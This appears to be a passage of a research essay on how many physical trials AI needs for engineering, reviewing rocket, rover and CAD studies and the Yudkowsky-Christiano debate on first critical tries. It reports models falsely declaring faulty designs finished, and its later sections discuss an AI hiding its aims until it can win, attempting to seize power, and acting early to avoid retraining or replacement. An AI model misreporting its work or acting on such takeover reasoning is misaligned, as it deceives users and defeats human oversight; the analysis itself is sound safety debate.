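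The two strongest models usually failed by declaring a faulty design finished, which accounted for 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Claude Opus 5's. In one run, a model cut a tiny fluid channel from the wrong side of a part. In another, a model gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the original circuit board, then reported that it had met every requirement. Scores were lowest in computer-aided manufacturing, the step that turns a design into instructions for machine tools. No model scored above 12.5 on those 16 tasks.

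Simulated tests seem to help with such errors. According to *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026), coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never produced a part that passed every engineering check. The exception was a version of GPT-5.5 that could retry after a strength simulation. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), which covers 46 families of mechanisms, found that agents succeeded more often when they ran simulated physical tests and were told what had gone wrong.

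Nearly all of these mistakes are visible in the design files. A careful engineer could notice a missing scale or a channel on the wrong side without touching any hardware, so physical trials would be an inefficient way to find them. This suggests that AI engineers were still limited by their reasoning and care in mid-2026. That may change once models stop making such mistakes.

### A rocket engine on paper

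*RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that produced a preliminary design for a thrust chamber, the part of a rocket engine where the propellants burn and escape through the nozzle. The engineers asked for a chamber that burns kerosene and liquid oxygen and produces 500 newtons of thrust, enough to hold up about 50 kg on Earth. An AI agent planned the work and ran specialised programs for performance, cooling, geometry, flow and strength.

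The agent started with the propellant mixture that gave the most thrust for a given flow. It then looked for cooling channels that would protect the wall, but none of the 74 versions it tried met every limit. The system's store of engineering knowledge contained an older cooling design and a warning that the best-performing mixture may be hard to cool. The engineers had already allowed the agent to use a higher proportion of fuel if cooling failed. When it did, 8 of the next 70 versions passed.

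It also caught its own mistake. It had combined one candidate's temperatures with another's shape, and it repeated the stress calculation even though the program had reported a pass. The models in Gao and colleagues' test often failed to make this kind of check.

Two injector layouts reached the final checks. The agent rejected one because it distributed the oxygen too unevenly. A simulation of the other predicted 472 newtons of thrust, about 6% below the target and within the 10% that the team allowed.

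He and his colleagues did not build or fire the engine. They say their simulations don't establish that it would ignite, burn stably or survive repeated use, and that it still needs tests with flowing liquid and with real combustion. Engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests to solve unstable burning in the F-1. A chamber this small may be much easier, but the design work doesn't show whether it is. The team roughly estimates that the AI's part would have taken a person about three hours, which is very little compared with the work of making and testing an engine.

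### Four rockets that flew

*RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI-designed hobby rockets, each about a metre tall, that engineers at Carnegie Mellon University flew in May 2026 on solid motors bought from a manufacturer. The team knew of Simonds' finding that language models were poor at improving from feedback, so they had ordinary software calculate stability, altitude and weight. A language model coordinated these programs and wrote the code for the parts.

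People did much of the rest. They guided the designs, made some parts in other software, prepared and ran the 3D printers, and filled cracks in the printed bodies with epoxy. The rocket that performed best also had the most human involvement.

All four rockets flew straight. A rocket flies straight if its centre of gravity is far enough ahead of the point where the air's sideways forces balance, and both points are fairly easy to calculate. A printed part's weight can differ from the estimate, but the team could weigh the real parts and correct the calculation. Like Apollo's navigation, this problem follows a simple law and depends on a few measurable quantities.

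The recoveries went less well. On the first rocket, the small charge that releases the parachute fired about 14 seconds after launch instead of 10, and the force of the late opening tore the body apart. The team suggested drilling the charge's delay element more precisely, which is a matter of workmanship. The second rocket failed to separate and hit the ground at high speed. The other two came down fit to fly again, although one landed in a tree and split when people retrieved it.

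Two of the rockets carried altimeters, and both flew lower than the software had predicted:

| Rocket | Predicted altitude | Measured altitude | Measured as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 339 m | 276 m | 81% |
| Fourth | 570 m | 479 m | 84% |

The two errors were similar, so the first rocket's flight could have improved the prediction for the fourth. If the team had reduced that prediction by the proportion that the first rocket fell short, it would have predicted 464 metres, 3% from the true figure. The rockets had different sizes and motors, so this close agreement may be partly luck. But one flight can provide a usable correction even when the team doesn't know whether the shortfall came from extra drag, weaker thrust or something else.

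These flights are modest evidence that existing records can be enough. The airframes were new, and a stable launch required no earlier flights of them. However, hobbyists have flown a great many rockets like these, and the hardest component, the motor, came ready-made. The rockets also had generous margins compared with anything that goes to orbit, with plastic walls 6 to 11 mm thick on two of them.

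### Machines that people had already built

In spaceflight, AI has mostly operated existing machines. NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes that Claude had planned, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). People normally plan these routes by studying images of the ground and choosing a series of points for the rover to pass through. A mistake can end a mission, as when the rover Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got free.

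Claude had never driven a rover, but engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave it data and lessons from years of driving, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. They then ran its plans through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL describes the route as made without input from human planners, but Anthropic says the engineers made minor changes before sending it. For example, they adjusted the path through a narrow corridor because photographs from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Claude had seen only images from above, so the correction came from extra data rather than better reasoning.

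The drives are a good example of inherited experience replacing new trials. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems, because the rover had already spent almost five years on Mars and could steer itself around obstacles between the planned points. The main benefit so far is speed. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time.

Two teams have also tested learned control on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that moves around the space station with electric fans. In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025), Chapin, Stewart and colleagues trained a controller for the US Naval Research Laboratory entirely in simulation. They used domain randomization, varying the robot's mass and destination. They then tested the controller in two other simulated settings and on a real Astrobee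 that floated on air above a granite table.

In May 2025, the learned controller had about seven minutes on the station and completed eight manoeuvres, including two attempts to dock. The first docking failed, possibly because the robot's estimate of its position was wrong. Onboard software detected the error and returned control to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. In earlier simulations, the learned controller had been less accurate than the standard one. Its advantage is that engineers can train a new behaviour in minutes or hours.

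A Stanford team gave AI a smaller role in February 2025. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes a neural network trained on about 13,000 simulated paths. The network suggested a path, and a conventional program improved it and enforced the safety limits. This cut the rounds of calculation the program needed by 60% on paths that involved turning, and by 50% with obstacles similar to those in the training data. Banerjee compared the method to planning a road trip from a route that people have already driven (Stanford, 2025), though the network's experience came from a simulator.

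The table separates the AI's contribution from what happened on real hardware:

| Project | What the AI did | Result on real hardware | Practice and tests beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stent | Redesigned the shape | None: simulation only | 15 simulations |
| Thrust chamber | Coordinated the design | None: nobody built it | 144 simulated cooling designs, plus flow and strength simulations |
| Hobby rockets | Designed most of each airframe, with human guidance | Four stable flights, two good recoveries | Repeated simulations and weighing of parts |
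| Perseverance | Planned two routes | Two successful drives | Years of data from human drivers and a simulated check |
| Astrobee, Naval Research Laboratory | Controlled the robot | Eight manoeuvres, including one failed docking | Training in simulation, then ground tests |
| Astrobee, Stanford | Suggested paths to a conventional program | One session on the station | About 13,000 simulated paths, then ground tests |

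People or ordinary factories did the manufacturing in every case. The operating results are the most impressive, but those systems were also the best protected against error. Perseverance's engineers could inspect the whole plan in advance, and Astrobee could stop and try again. Neither safeguard is available once a rocket engine has started to burn up.

### Where a computer can check the answer

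AI has advanced much further in fields where results can be checked easily and exactly. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

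Software can be checked in a similar way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. People had needed 20 person-years to verify the core of one operating system, seL4. As in the formal verification of chips, the new proofs cover only stated properties, such as that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Within those limits, a trial would add nothing, because the computer checks the same file that people run, whereas an engine differs from its drawing.

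Rentosertib is a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI. The company gave it to the first patient in a final-stage trial in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. A more intelligent AI might choose a drug with a better chance of passing its trials, but doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see what happened to their lungs.

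AI's success in mathematics may owe a lot to practice with perfect feedback. Because proofs are easy to check, a model can attempt thousands of them and learn each time whether it succeeded, much as Simonds' small model learned from thousands of simulated rockets. This success therefore doesn't show that AI already has enough intelligence for engineering and lacks only trials. An AI with this practice in mathematics could still be a careless engineer, as the errors with professional software suggest.

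### Who chooses better experiments?

One of the most useful measures of AI for hard engineering is how much it learns from each experiment it chooses. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power used by the experiments. The efficiency of AI models on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

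If the same ratio applied to an engine that experts could perfect in 100 firings, the AI would need about 43. Its advantage might be smaller, though, because experiments on AI models run on computers, where researchers can repeat them almost exactly and try them first at a small scale. Engineers on the F-1 could do neither. The AI's training data also probably contain far more about AI research than about the details of combustion tests. On the other hand, a firing costs much more than a small computer experiment, so an AI would have reason to think much longer before each firing.

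None of these projects directly compared an AI with a team of experienced engineers. To do so, researchers would give both identical test stands and the same unstable engine, let each choose its own firings, and count how many each needed to make the engine stable. Without such a test, the evidence from hardware is compatible with an AI that halves the number of trials and with one that cuts it a hundredfold.

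## Does having only one attempt change the answer?

An attempt is irretrievable if nobody can repair its failure or try again. If a space agency can afford two Mars probes, each with an independent 80% chance of success, there is a 96% chance that at least one will succeed. An agency that can afford only one probe has to cut its chance of failure from 20% to 4% to do as well, and it can't use data from the first probe to improve a second. Having only one attempt therefore raises the standard it must meet, though engineers can still run tests on the ground.

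### Two lost probes

Yudkowsky thinks that irretrievability makes advanced AI extremely dangerous, and he explained why in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Two of Yudkowsky's main examples are NASA probes.

Viking 1 had worked on the surface of Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had expected faults, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent a program to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The program accidentally overwrote the code that pointed the antenna. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact. Repairs depended on the antenna, so engineers couldn't fix a fault in the software that pointed it.

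Preventing that mistake required no new knowledge of Mars. Engineers made it on Earth and might have caught it by testing the update on a replica, although the failing battery gave them little time. Viking 1 also fits poorly with pessimism about first attempts. It was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, it succeeded, and the lander worked for about 25 times its planned 90 days.

Mars Observer is stronger evidence. It cost $813 million and flew for 330 days before NASA lost contact. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the probe brought its engine back into use. Engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry, but their ground tests hadn't reproduced eleven months in a vacuum without gravity.

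Yudkowsky takes this as proof that even serious people with the right theory can fail at something new. But a more suspicious reasoner might have asked how long anyone had tested such a valve. NASA's investigators later criticized the project for relying too much on equipment designed for satellites in Earth orbit, whose missions were quite different. A long bench test might have revealed the leak, so the case is better evidence for claim (c), that success takes some new trials, than for the view that nobody could have succeeded the first time.

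### From probes to superintelligence

People can safely experiment only on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that whatever they learn must then hold for the first AI that is strong enough to do so, and that the two cases differ in an important way because the experiments are safe. Lending somebody ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a thief might repay the ten dollars and wait for the billion. An AI with hidden aims might also behave well until it judged that it could win. Rocket engineers don't have this problem, because being watched doesn't change how a valve works.

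Yudkowsky adds that AI developers understand their systems' thinking far less well than NASA understood space. He therefore expects the first attempt to align a superintelligence to fail. NASA could build another probe after losing Mars Observer, but a failed attempt at alignment would leave nobody alive to try again.

Approaching the dangerous version in small steps doesn't necessarily help. One commenter noted that if you fear a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, you learn little from seeing that one a tenth as powerful did not. Physicists faced this question before the first nuclear test in 1945. They had no safe way to test it, so they calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and they were right. In 1954, however, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb to release as much energy as about 6 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed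 that one ingredient would contribute almost nothing. Calculation can give the right answer when there is only one attempt, but even very able people can be wrong by a factor of two and a half.

### What does a first-time success cost?

Yudkowsky and Christiano had an earlier round of this argument after SpaceX lost the first full-scale Starship in 2023. Yudkowsky presented the loss as a sign that people couldn't get something as hard as AI alignment right the first time. Christiano replied that this confused "no opportunity to experiment" with "can't retry if you fail". He agreed that SpaceX would have needed experiments for even a 50% chance of a successful first launch, but a company that can't repeat the launch can still do those experiments.

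Christiano thought the useful question was how much more a project costs if its first full attempt has to work. An extra 10% would be a real but manageable burden, and even a doubling would be far from hopeless. A tenfold increase would create a hard political problem, presumably because no company would pay that much while its rivals moved ahead.

The loss of Starship is weak evidence about which figure is right, because SpaceX could tolerate failure and Christiano saw no sign that it had tried hard to avoid it. He thought the explosion showed only that a development programme without failures would have cost at least 1% more, or perhaps 10%. His own guess for the added cost of doing without test flights was much higher, but he based it on other evidence. Builders who can tolerate failure often choose harder projects or skip precautions. A trapeze artist performing without a net instead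 chooses a routine well within reach and practises until a fall is very unlikely.

Another participant thought Christiano's figures were far too low, and said that even on a fairly generous assumption, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% would take ten times the money and time. Christiano thought that assumption was reasonable, but said that Starship had started with a chance of failure well above 90%, and that the issue was how hard it would have been to get out of that range.

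The cost depends heavily on how engineers find a project's faults. The table compares two simple cases. In the first, halving the chance of failure doubles the total cost. In the second, each independent review halves the chance of failure and adds 5% of the original cost.

| Chance of failure | Cost if each halving doubles it | Cost if each halving takes one review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
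| 5% | 2 | 1.05 |
| 2.5% | 4 | 1.10 |
| 1.25% | 8 | 1.15 |

Reviews are this effective only if the reviewers notice different things. If they all trust the same valve for the same reason, the tenth review adds almost nothing. Nobody has shown which column better describes AI alignment.

A former aerospace engineer who commented on *Irretrievability* wrote that until about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats (tiny satellites, often built by universities) never made contact or went silent within days. That share later fell to around 20%. The engineer thought this was mostly because some companies launched many copies of one design, and newcomers could buy parts that had already flown. If so, much of the improvement came from trials, including other people's. The engineer also guessed that a clever, well-funded but careless team would have about a 0.3% chance of landing a probe on its first attempt.

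### Do earlier experiments teach enough?

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from experiments before the attempt that matters, but answers Christiano's distinction by arguing that what they learn may not be enough to save them. France learned a great deal from the First World War and spent heavily on the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border. Its planners thought an army would need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to send troops. In 1940 the Germans got through faster than the French could respond, and France fell before it could use what it had just learned.

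In 2022, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky often treats the need to succeed on the first critical try as if it meant that people can't learn anything beforehand. A defender of Yudkowsky called this a straw man. Another commenter found that *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list from that year, does say people can gather information from weaker systems. But the list is extremely negative about what that information would be worth, so the commenter judged Christiano's summary to be a mild exaggeration, which seems fair.

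Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher whom the defender had also criticized, replied that he agrees some attempts will have to succeed. He expects work with weaker AIs to reduce the danger substantially, and thinks Yudkowsky hasn't answered the best reasons for expecting this. The remaining disagreement is about how much people can learn from one generation of AI that still holds for the next, and we can't estimate that from the examples of two probes and a war.

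Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, noted that a try can be more or less of a "first". Sending the first rocket into orbit is very much a first try, but sending up an eleventh identical capsule with different astronauts hardly is. A try is critical if its failure would be unacceptable.

Kokotajlo expects several such attempts with AI, because each generation will help build the next. If people had to succeed only once, he would give them about a two-thirds chance. With two independent attempts at those odds, the chance that both succeed is about 44%. These are his guesses, and he thinks competition between companies makes the real odds worse. But people can improve the odds by making tests more realistic, so that the real attempt is less new, or by adding safeguards, so that a failure is less likely to be catastrophic.

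### Would an AI have only one attempt too?

A reader of the essay asked whether an AI that tried to seize power would face the same difficulty. If first attempts usually fail, the AI's should fail too.

One reply was that war gives both sides a single attempt, and one of them often wins. Germany, for example, had only one attempt at its Ardennes plan, because its army could hardly surprise France the same way twice. But a side can win a war with an imperfect plan if it makes fewer serious mistakes than its opponent, whereas engineers launching a probe have no opponent whose mistakes can make up for their own.

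Another reply was that an adult playing a single game of chess against a baby has little to fear from having only one attempt. The questioner answered that a chess program can play out the whole game in advance, but nobody can simulate an entire society. The questioner added that the first AI to make the attempt would have no record of earlier ones to learn from.

The AI might also get more than one attempt, since it can try again if nobody notices a failure or people blame it on something else. One commenter guessed that an AI might have between 10 and 1,000 attempts. But people who catch an AI in the act learn from the attempt and may shut it down. An AI also might not be able to wait until it is ready. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that its developers might change its goals in further training or replace it with a newer model. The AI could then have to choose between acting unprepared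 and losing its chance, a pressure similar to the one on companies in a race.

### Machines whose parts nobody has tested

The argument over symmetry is clearest when an AI would need a new kind of machine. In *Contra EY*, Nikita Sokolsky argued that an AI that relies on human workers for its electricity and computer chips can't safely turn against them until it has a replacement for them. The AI would have to be confident that the replacement worked, and Sokolsky asked how it could be without trial and error.

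Sokolsky's estimate of at least 30 years rests partly on history. The first submarine to sink a warship came 63 years after an early submarine in 1800, and a mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after the first synthetic mRNA. Commenters objected that few people were working on these problems for much of that time, and that inventors often had to wait for better materials. They also questioned when Sokolsky stopped counting. Sokolsky had counted the years until factories mass-produced aeroplanes, but one commenter noted that about 200,000 aeroplanes were used in the First World War, only some 15 years after the Wright brothers began work.

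*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* relies less on history. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, because manufacturers have already studied every chip on it. Nobody has a catalogue of well-understood parts for self-replicating nanoscale machines. The author therefore thinks that even 10,000 parallel attempts would fail, because the data needed to design them don't exist. The author accepts that this could change as researchers learn more about such machines. Quantum computers might also greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, though the author thinks this is unlikely.

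The replies offered several ways for an AI to need fewer trials:

- It could reason with fewer mistakes. People need constant feedback partly because they get so many steps wrong.
- It could combine many weak clues from published experiments that no human has read together.
- It could choose designs that are easy to predict, with a wide margin for what it doesn't know.
- It could pursue several plans in parallel, and give each one fallbacks or a way to correct itself.

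Parallel plans are powerful if they fail for different reasons. If each has a 10% chance of success and they are independent, 22 plans give a 90% chance that at least one works. But if there is a 50% chance that some unknown fact about nanoscale machines would make them all fail, no number of plans can raise the chance of success above 50%. The plans have to rely on different assumptions about the world, and a designer can't easily tell whether they do when the important fact is unknown.

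Yudkowsky replied that people who reasoned this way in 2008 would have said even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. Programs much weaker than a superintelligence now predict most protein shapes well. He had claimed only that an AI could do this for proteins chosen to be predictable, so the result went beyond his claim. The essay's author answered that proteins are made of a few simple building blocks, and that predicting a protein's shape still doesn't show what it will do. Finding reliable designs, such as the first good transistors, also took many experiments.

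The commenter who defended the AI's prospects at greatest length leaned only slightly towards thinking that a superintelligence could succeed without first running experiments, and wouldn't have bet either way at even odds.

Hindsight makes the question harder to settle. A programmer noted that almost every software failure looks avoidable afterwards, yet people can't write large programs without trial and error. He or she suspected that physical engineering is similar, except that the explanation may come decades later. Even when a failure was avoidable in principle, we can't tell from that how much intelligence it would have taken to find the answer in time.

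### Can people need many trials and an AI few?

It can be true both that people can't align a superintelligence on the first attempt and that the superintelligence could build a new kind of machine on its first attempt. The claims are compatible if most of the trials people need make up for mistakes and missed clues, rather than for facts missing from the records.

Suppose a design takes 100 steps of reasoning, one mistake ruins it, and the records contain every fact needed. A person who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 37% of the time, while an AI that is right 99.99% of the time succeeds 99% of the time. But if there is an independent 50% chance that the records lack an essential fact, the person's chance of success falls to 18% and the AI's to about 50%. Without new data, even perfect reasoning would succeed only 50% of the time.

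The tasks also differ, because the AI has to predict how molecules behave, while the people have to predict a mind more capable than their own that may be deliberately hiding its aims. The AI may also be able to choose the most predictable of many designs. Yudkowsky thinks that competent engineers succeed largely because they refuse projects beyond their understanding, and that AI companies are not refusing such projects.

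Someone can also consistently hold the opposite combination, that people will learn to align AI step by step but an AI would need decades to develop new machines. This makes sense if researchers can test AI models quickly on computers while the AI has to wait for slow physical experiments. It also requires that an AI's behaviour in tests be a good guide to its behaviour when it has real power.

Each side's evidence also applies to its own position. If the loss of Mars Observer shows that good physics and careful work don't guarantee success on the first attempt, then a superintelligence's first design for a new machine could fail too, unless a better reasoner would have suspected the valve. If a better reasoner would have suspected it, then AI assistants might also find flaws in people's plans for aligning the next AI, provided that people could trust their advice. And if no mind can do without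 trials, then the developers of the first superintelligence need them too, and may need some that nobody can run safely.

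## How fast could advanced AI move in physical engineering?

Suppose human engineers would need ten years to develop a new machine: four years of thinking and six years of building and testing, with no overlap. An AI that did the thinking instantly would finish in six years, only about 1.7 times as fast. An AI that thought at human speed but needed only a third of the building and testing would also take six years. An AI with both advantages would take two years, five times as fast as the humans.

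Faster factories and parallel tests could shorten the project further. Suppose the six years consist of twelve rounds. In each round, engineers spend four months building hardware and two months testing it, and the results determine what they build next. The table adds one improvement at a time:

| Improvement | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 6 years | 1.7 |
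| Better choice of tests: 4 rounds instead of 12 | 2 years | 5 |
| Faster factory: one month of building per round instead of four | 1 year | 10 |
| Several versions tested side by side: 2 rounds instead of 4 | 6 months | 20 |

One slow test can greatly reduce this speed-up. If the finished machine must also run for a year without failing, the human project takes eleven years and the AI's takes eighteen months, so the speed-up falls from 20 times to about seven.

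Parallel testing saves time but often takes more tests. Suppose engineers want to find the smallest of 1,000 fuel hole sizes that keeps an engine stable, and they know that every larger hole will work too. With one engine, they can halve the range with each firing and finish after ten firings in a row. With nine engines, they can cut the range to a tenth in each round, which takes three rounds and 27 firings. They would need 999 engines to finish in a single round.

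In the best case, then, a project takes this long:

time = thinking time + (trials needed ÷ trials at once) × time per trial

Real projects take longer than this formula predicts because some trials depend on the results of others. With nine engines, the formula predicts that ten firings would take little more than one round, but the search for the right hole takes three rounds.

### Replacing equipment with thought

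Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs, such as workers and machines, combine to produce output. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on AI research, applies it to thinking and computing power. With equipment in place of computing power, the formula is:

pace of progress = (a × thinking^ρ + b × equipment^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Thinking and equipment are multiples of today's amounts, and their weights, a and b, add up to 1. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and the equipment stays the same, even unlimited thinking can't raise the pace above b^(1/ρ).

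The ten-year project with instant thinking is the case where ρ is −1, a is 0.4 and b is 0.6. The ceiling is then 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.7, because thinking faster saves no testing at all. Values of ρ closer to zero mean that thought can replace more of the equipment:

| ρ | Highest possible speed-up, equal weights | Highest possible speed-up, weights of the ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.7 |
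| −0.4 | About 6 | 3.6 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 13 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 165 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

The essay puts economists' estimates between −1.2 and −0.15, with about −0.4 for American manufacturing. With equal weights, that range implies a maximum speed-up of roughly 2 to 100 times. The speed-up also approaches its maximum slowly. At −0.2, a thousand times as much thinking raises the pace about tenfold, and a million times as much raises it about 24-fold.

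There are good reasons not to rely on these estimates. Economists typically measured the effects of roughly twofold changes in the amount of labour per machine, while AI could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. The essay describes a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. Over longer periods, firms also reorganize to use whatever they have in abundance, which moves ρ towards zero. The essay suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganize AI research in days or weeks. It concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

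Advanced AI would probably speed up hardware engineering less than AI research. Reorganizing a factory means making and moving machines, which takes longer than changing a research plan. AI researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate, and more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same computers. The essay itself notes that a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of a smaller experiment. Engineers use scale models, but the small research engines built for the F-1 couldn't reproduce its combustion.

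A deeper problem, which a commenter pointed out, is that the formula treats both inputs alike. Suppose an AI company had today's staff but only one person with an abacus for computing power. With ρ near −0.4, the formula implies that today's computers would speed up its research only about fourfold, which is absurd. It would similarly put a low limit on how much all later wind tunnels and factories could have helped the Wright brothers. The formula is useful for showing how much depends on substitution, but not for calculating a speed limit.

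In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Kording reaches a similar conclusion from work with the economist Ioana Marinescu. They divide the economy into tasks that need only information and tasks that need bodies or equipment. Because people need both kinds of output, adding intelligence helps less and less if physical capacity stays fixed. Kording thinks the result depends on how easily the output of information tasks can replace physical output, which economists could measure but haven't.

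One reader replied that intelligence may be the main thing holding robots back, in which case smarter AI would quickly increase physical capacity too. The formula's ceiling rises in proportion to the equipment, so a country with unlimited thinking could go twice as fast if it had twice as many test stands.

### How many trials would an AI need?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, thinks intelligence has an upper limit. In posts quoted on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, he describes intelligence as how efficiently a mind converts experience into skill. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes hardly any difference. Chollet thinks able people are not quite at the limit. He adds that machines would also have more speed and memory, but that people can get much of that benefit from tools.

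There is a limit to how few trials an engineer can learn from, since even Solomonoff's ideal predictor makes some mistakes before it learns how its environment works. If human engineers were close to that limit, an AI would need nearly as many trials as they do. But the best engineers might be close to it while their organizations are far from it. For example, the Apollo 11 computer alarms could have been predicted from facts that different engineers knew but had not put together.

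In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell accepts that people learn well from few examples, but thinks they do so only on certain problems. People can consider about seven things at once. Someone can record 500 measurements in a notebook, but still has to compare them a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's main example is AlphaFold, which found patterns in proteins that people had failed to find in decades of trying.

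AlphaFold is good evidence that machines can use data that people can't, but weaker evidence that they need less data, because it was trained on a huge archive of solved protein structures. *TasteVal* is more direct evidence about how many trials are needed, since Claude Opus 5.5 got more out of each experiment than the best human attempts did. If AI models extend that lead much further, human experts can't have been near the limit of what can be learned from each experiment, at least in AI research.

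Smith suggests that some physical processes, such as turbulence or the behaviour of plasma, might follow "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to understand or explain. AI might still learn to use them, as it learned to use language without anyone working out the rules. Combustion in a rocket engine could be another example. But an AI would need data to learn such a law, and the 3,200 tests of the F-1 may not cover a different kind of engine.

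Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more optimistic argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". He thinks the returns are high for major discoveries in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. CRISPR, for example, is part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

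Amodei guesses that an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in people expecting large benefits, but he gives reasons that others can check. The argument from CRISPR applies to engineering problems when the missing idea is already in the literature, but not to an engine whose behaviour nobody has measured.

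### How long does each trial take?

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one. Both would be at least a hundred times today's pace. The single year is harder because experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat them some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. If an experiment takes six months, researchers can run only two in a row in one year, but twenty in ten years. More laboratories could pursue more discoveries at the same time, but they couldn't fit ten such experiments into a year if each depended on the one before.

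Trips to Mars are a more extreme example. With ordinary rockets, a good opportunity to launch comes about every 26 months. If each of four probes had to use lessons from the flight before it, the last would leave six and a half years after the first. Sending ten probes at each opportunity would produce more data but wouldn't shorten the wait between opportunities.

Better designs can make some trials shorter. Amodei notes that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect the benefit. As a rule of thumb, a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Similarly, a few tests can show that a part is safe if it's far stronger than necessary, though engineers rarely have that much margin on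 a space probe.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect trials to stay slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. According to Prospect magazine, they think AI will take decades, not months, to transform most fields. Hospital AI systems that predict conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

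In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that developers have to wait for real use to learn how an AI fails, and that people may not want to be the ones who suffer the failures. He and Cotra discuss how the harm done by errors therefore affects how fast AI can improve. An AI's mistakes do less harm when it writes a research report than when it spends a customer's money. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the AI, so they would remain even if it learned to improve itself.

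Their argument is strongest for medicines, airliners and anything else that puts the public at risk. It's weaker for an engine on a test stand, because the owner can risk an explosion without needing a hospital or an airline to adopt anything. SpaceX flew Starship fifteen times while still finding basic faults. Narayanan's speed limit would then apply mostly after the engine worked, when somebody wanted to use it to carry passengers.

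Narayanan also described evidence that would count against the idea of a speed limit, including skills that transfer well from games to open-ended tasks and simulations realistic enough to replace practice in the world. The racing drone Swift, which learned mostly in simulation, is a small example of simulation replacing practice, although a race course is far simpler than a hospital.

### Running more trials and pooling the results

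AI could increase the number of trials engineers can run as well as reduce the number they need. If robots can build and operate test equipment, engineers can run more tests at once, around the clock. Every copy of an AI can also learn from every test, because the owner of a thousand AI-controlled machines can use all their data to train one model for the whole fleet. A human engineer who finds a fault may mention it to a few colleagues or write a report that few people read.

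This helps most with rare faults. If a type of engine fails at random about once in 10,000 hours, one engine running continuously will fail about once every fourteen months, but among a thousand engines there will be a failure about every ten hours. It helps less with wear. If a bearing cracks after 10,000 hours, a thousand new engines will still run for nearly fourteen months before anyone sees a crack, unless engineers find a reliable way to wear out bearings faster.

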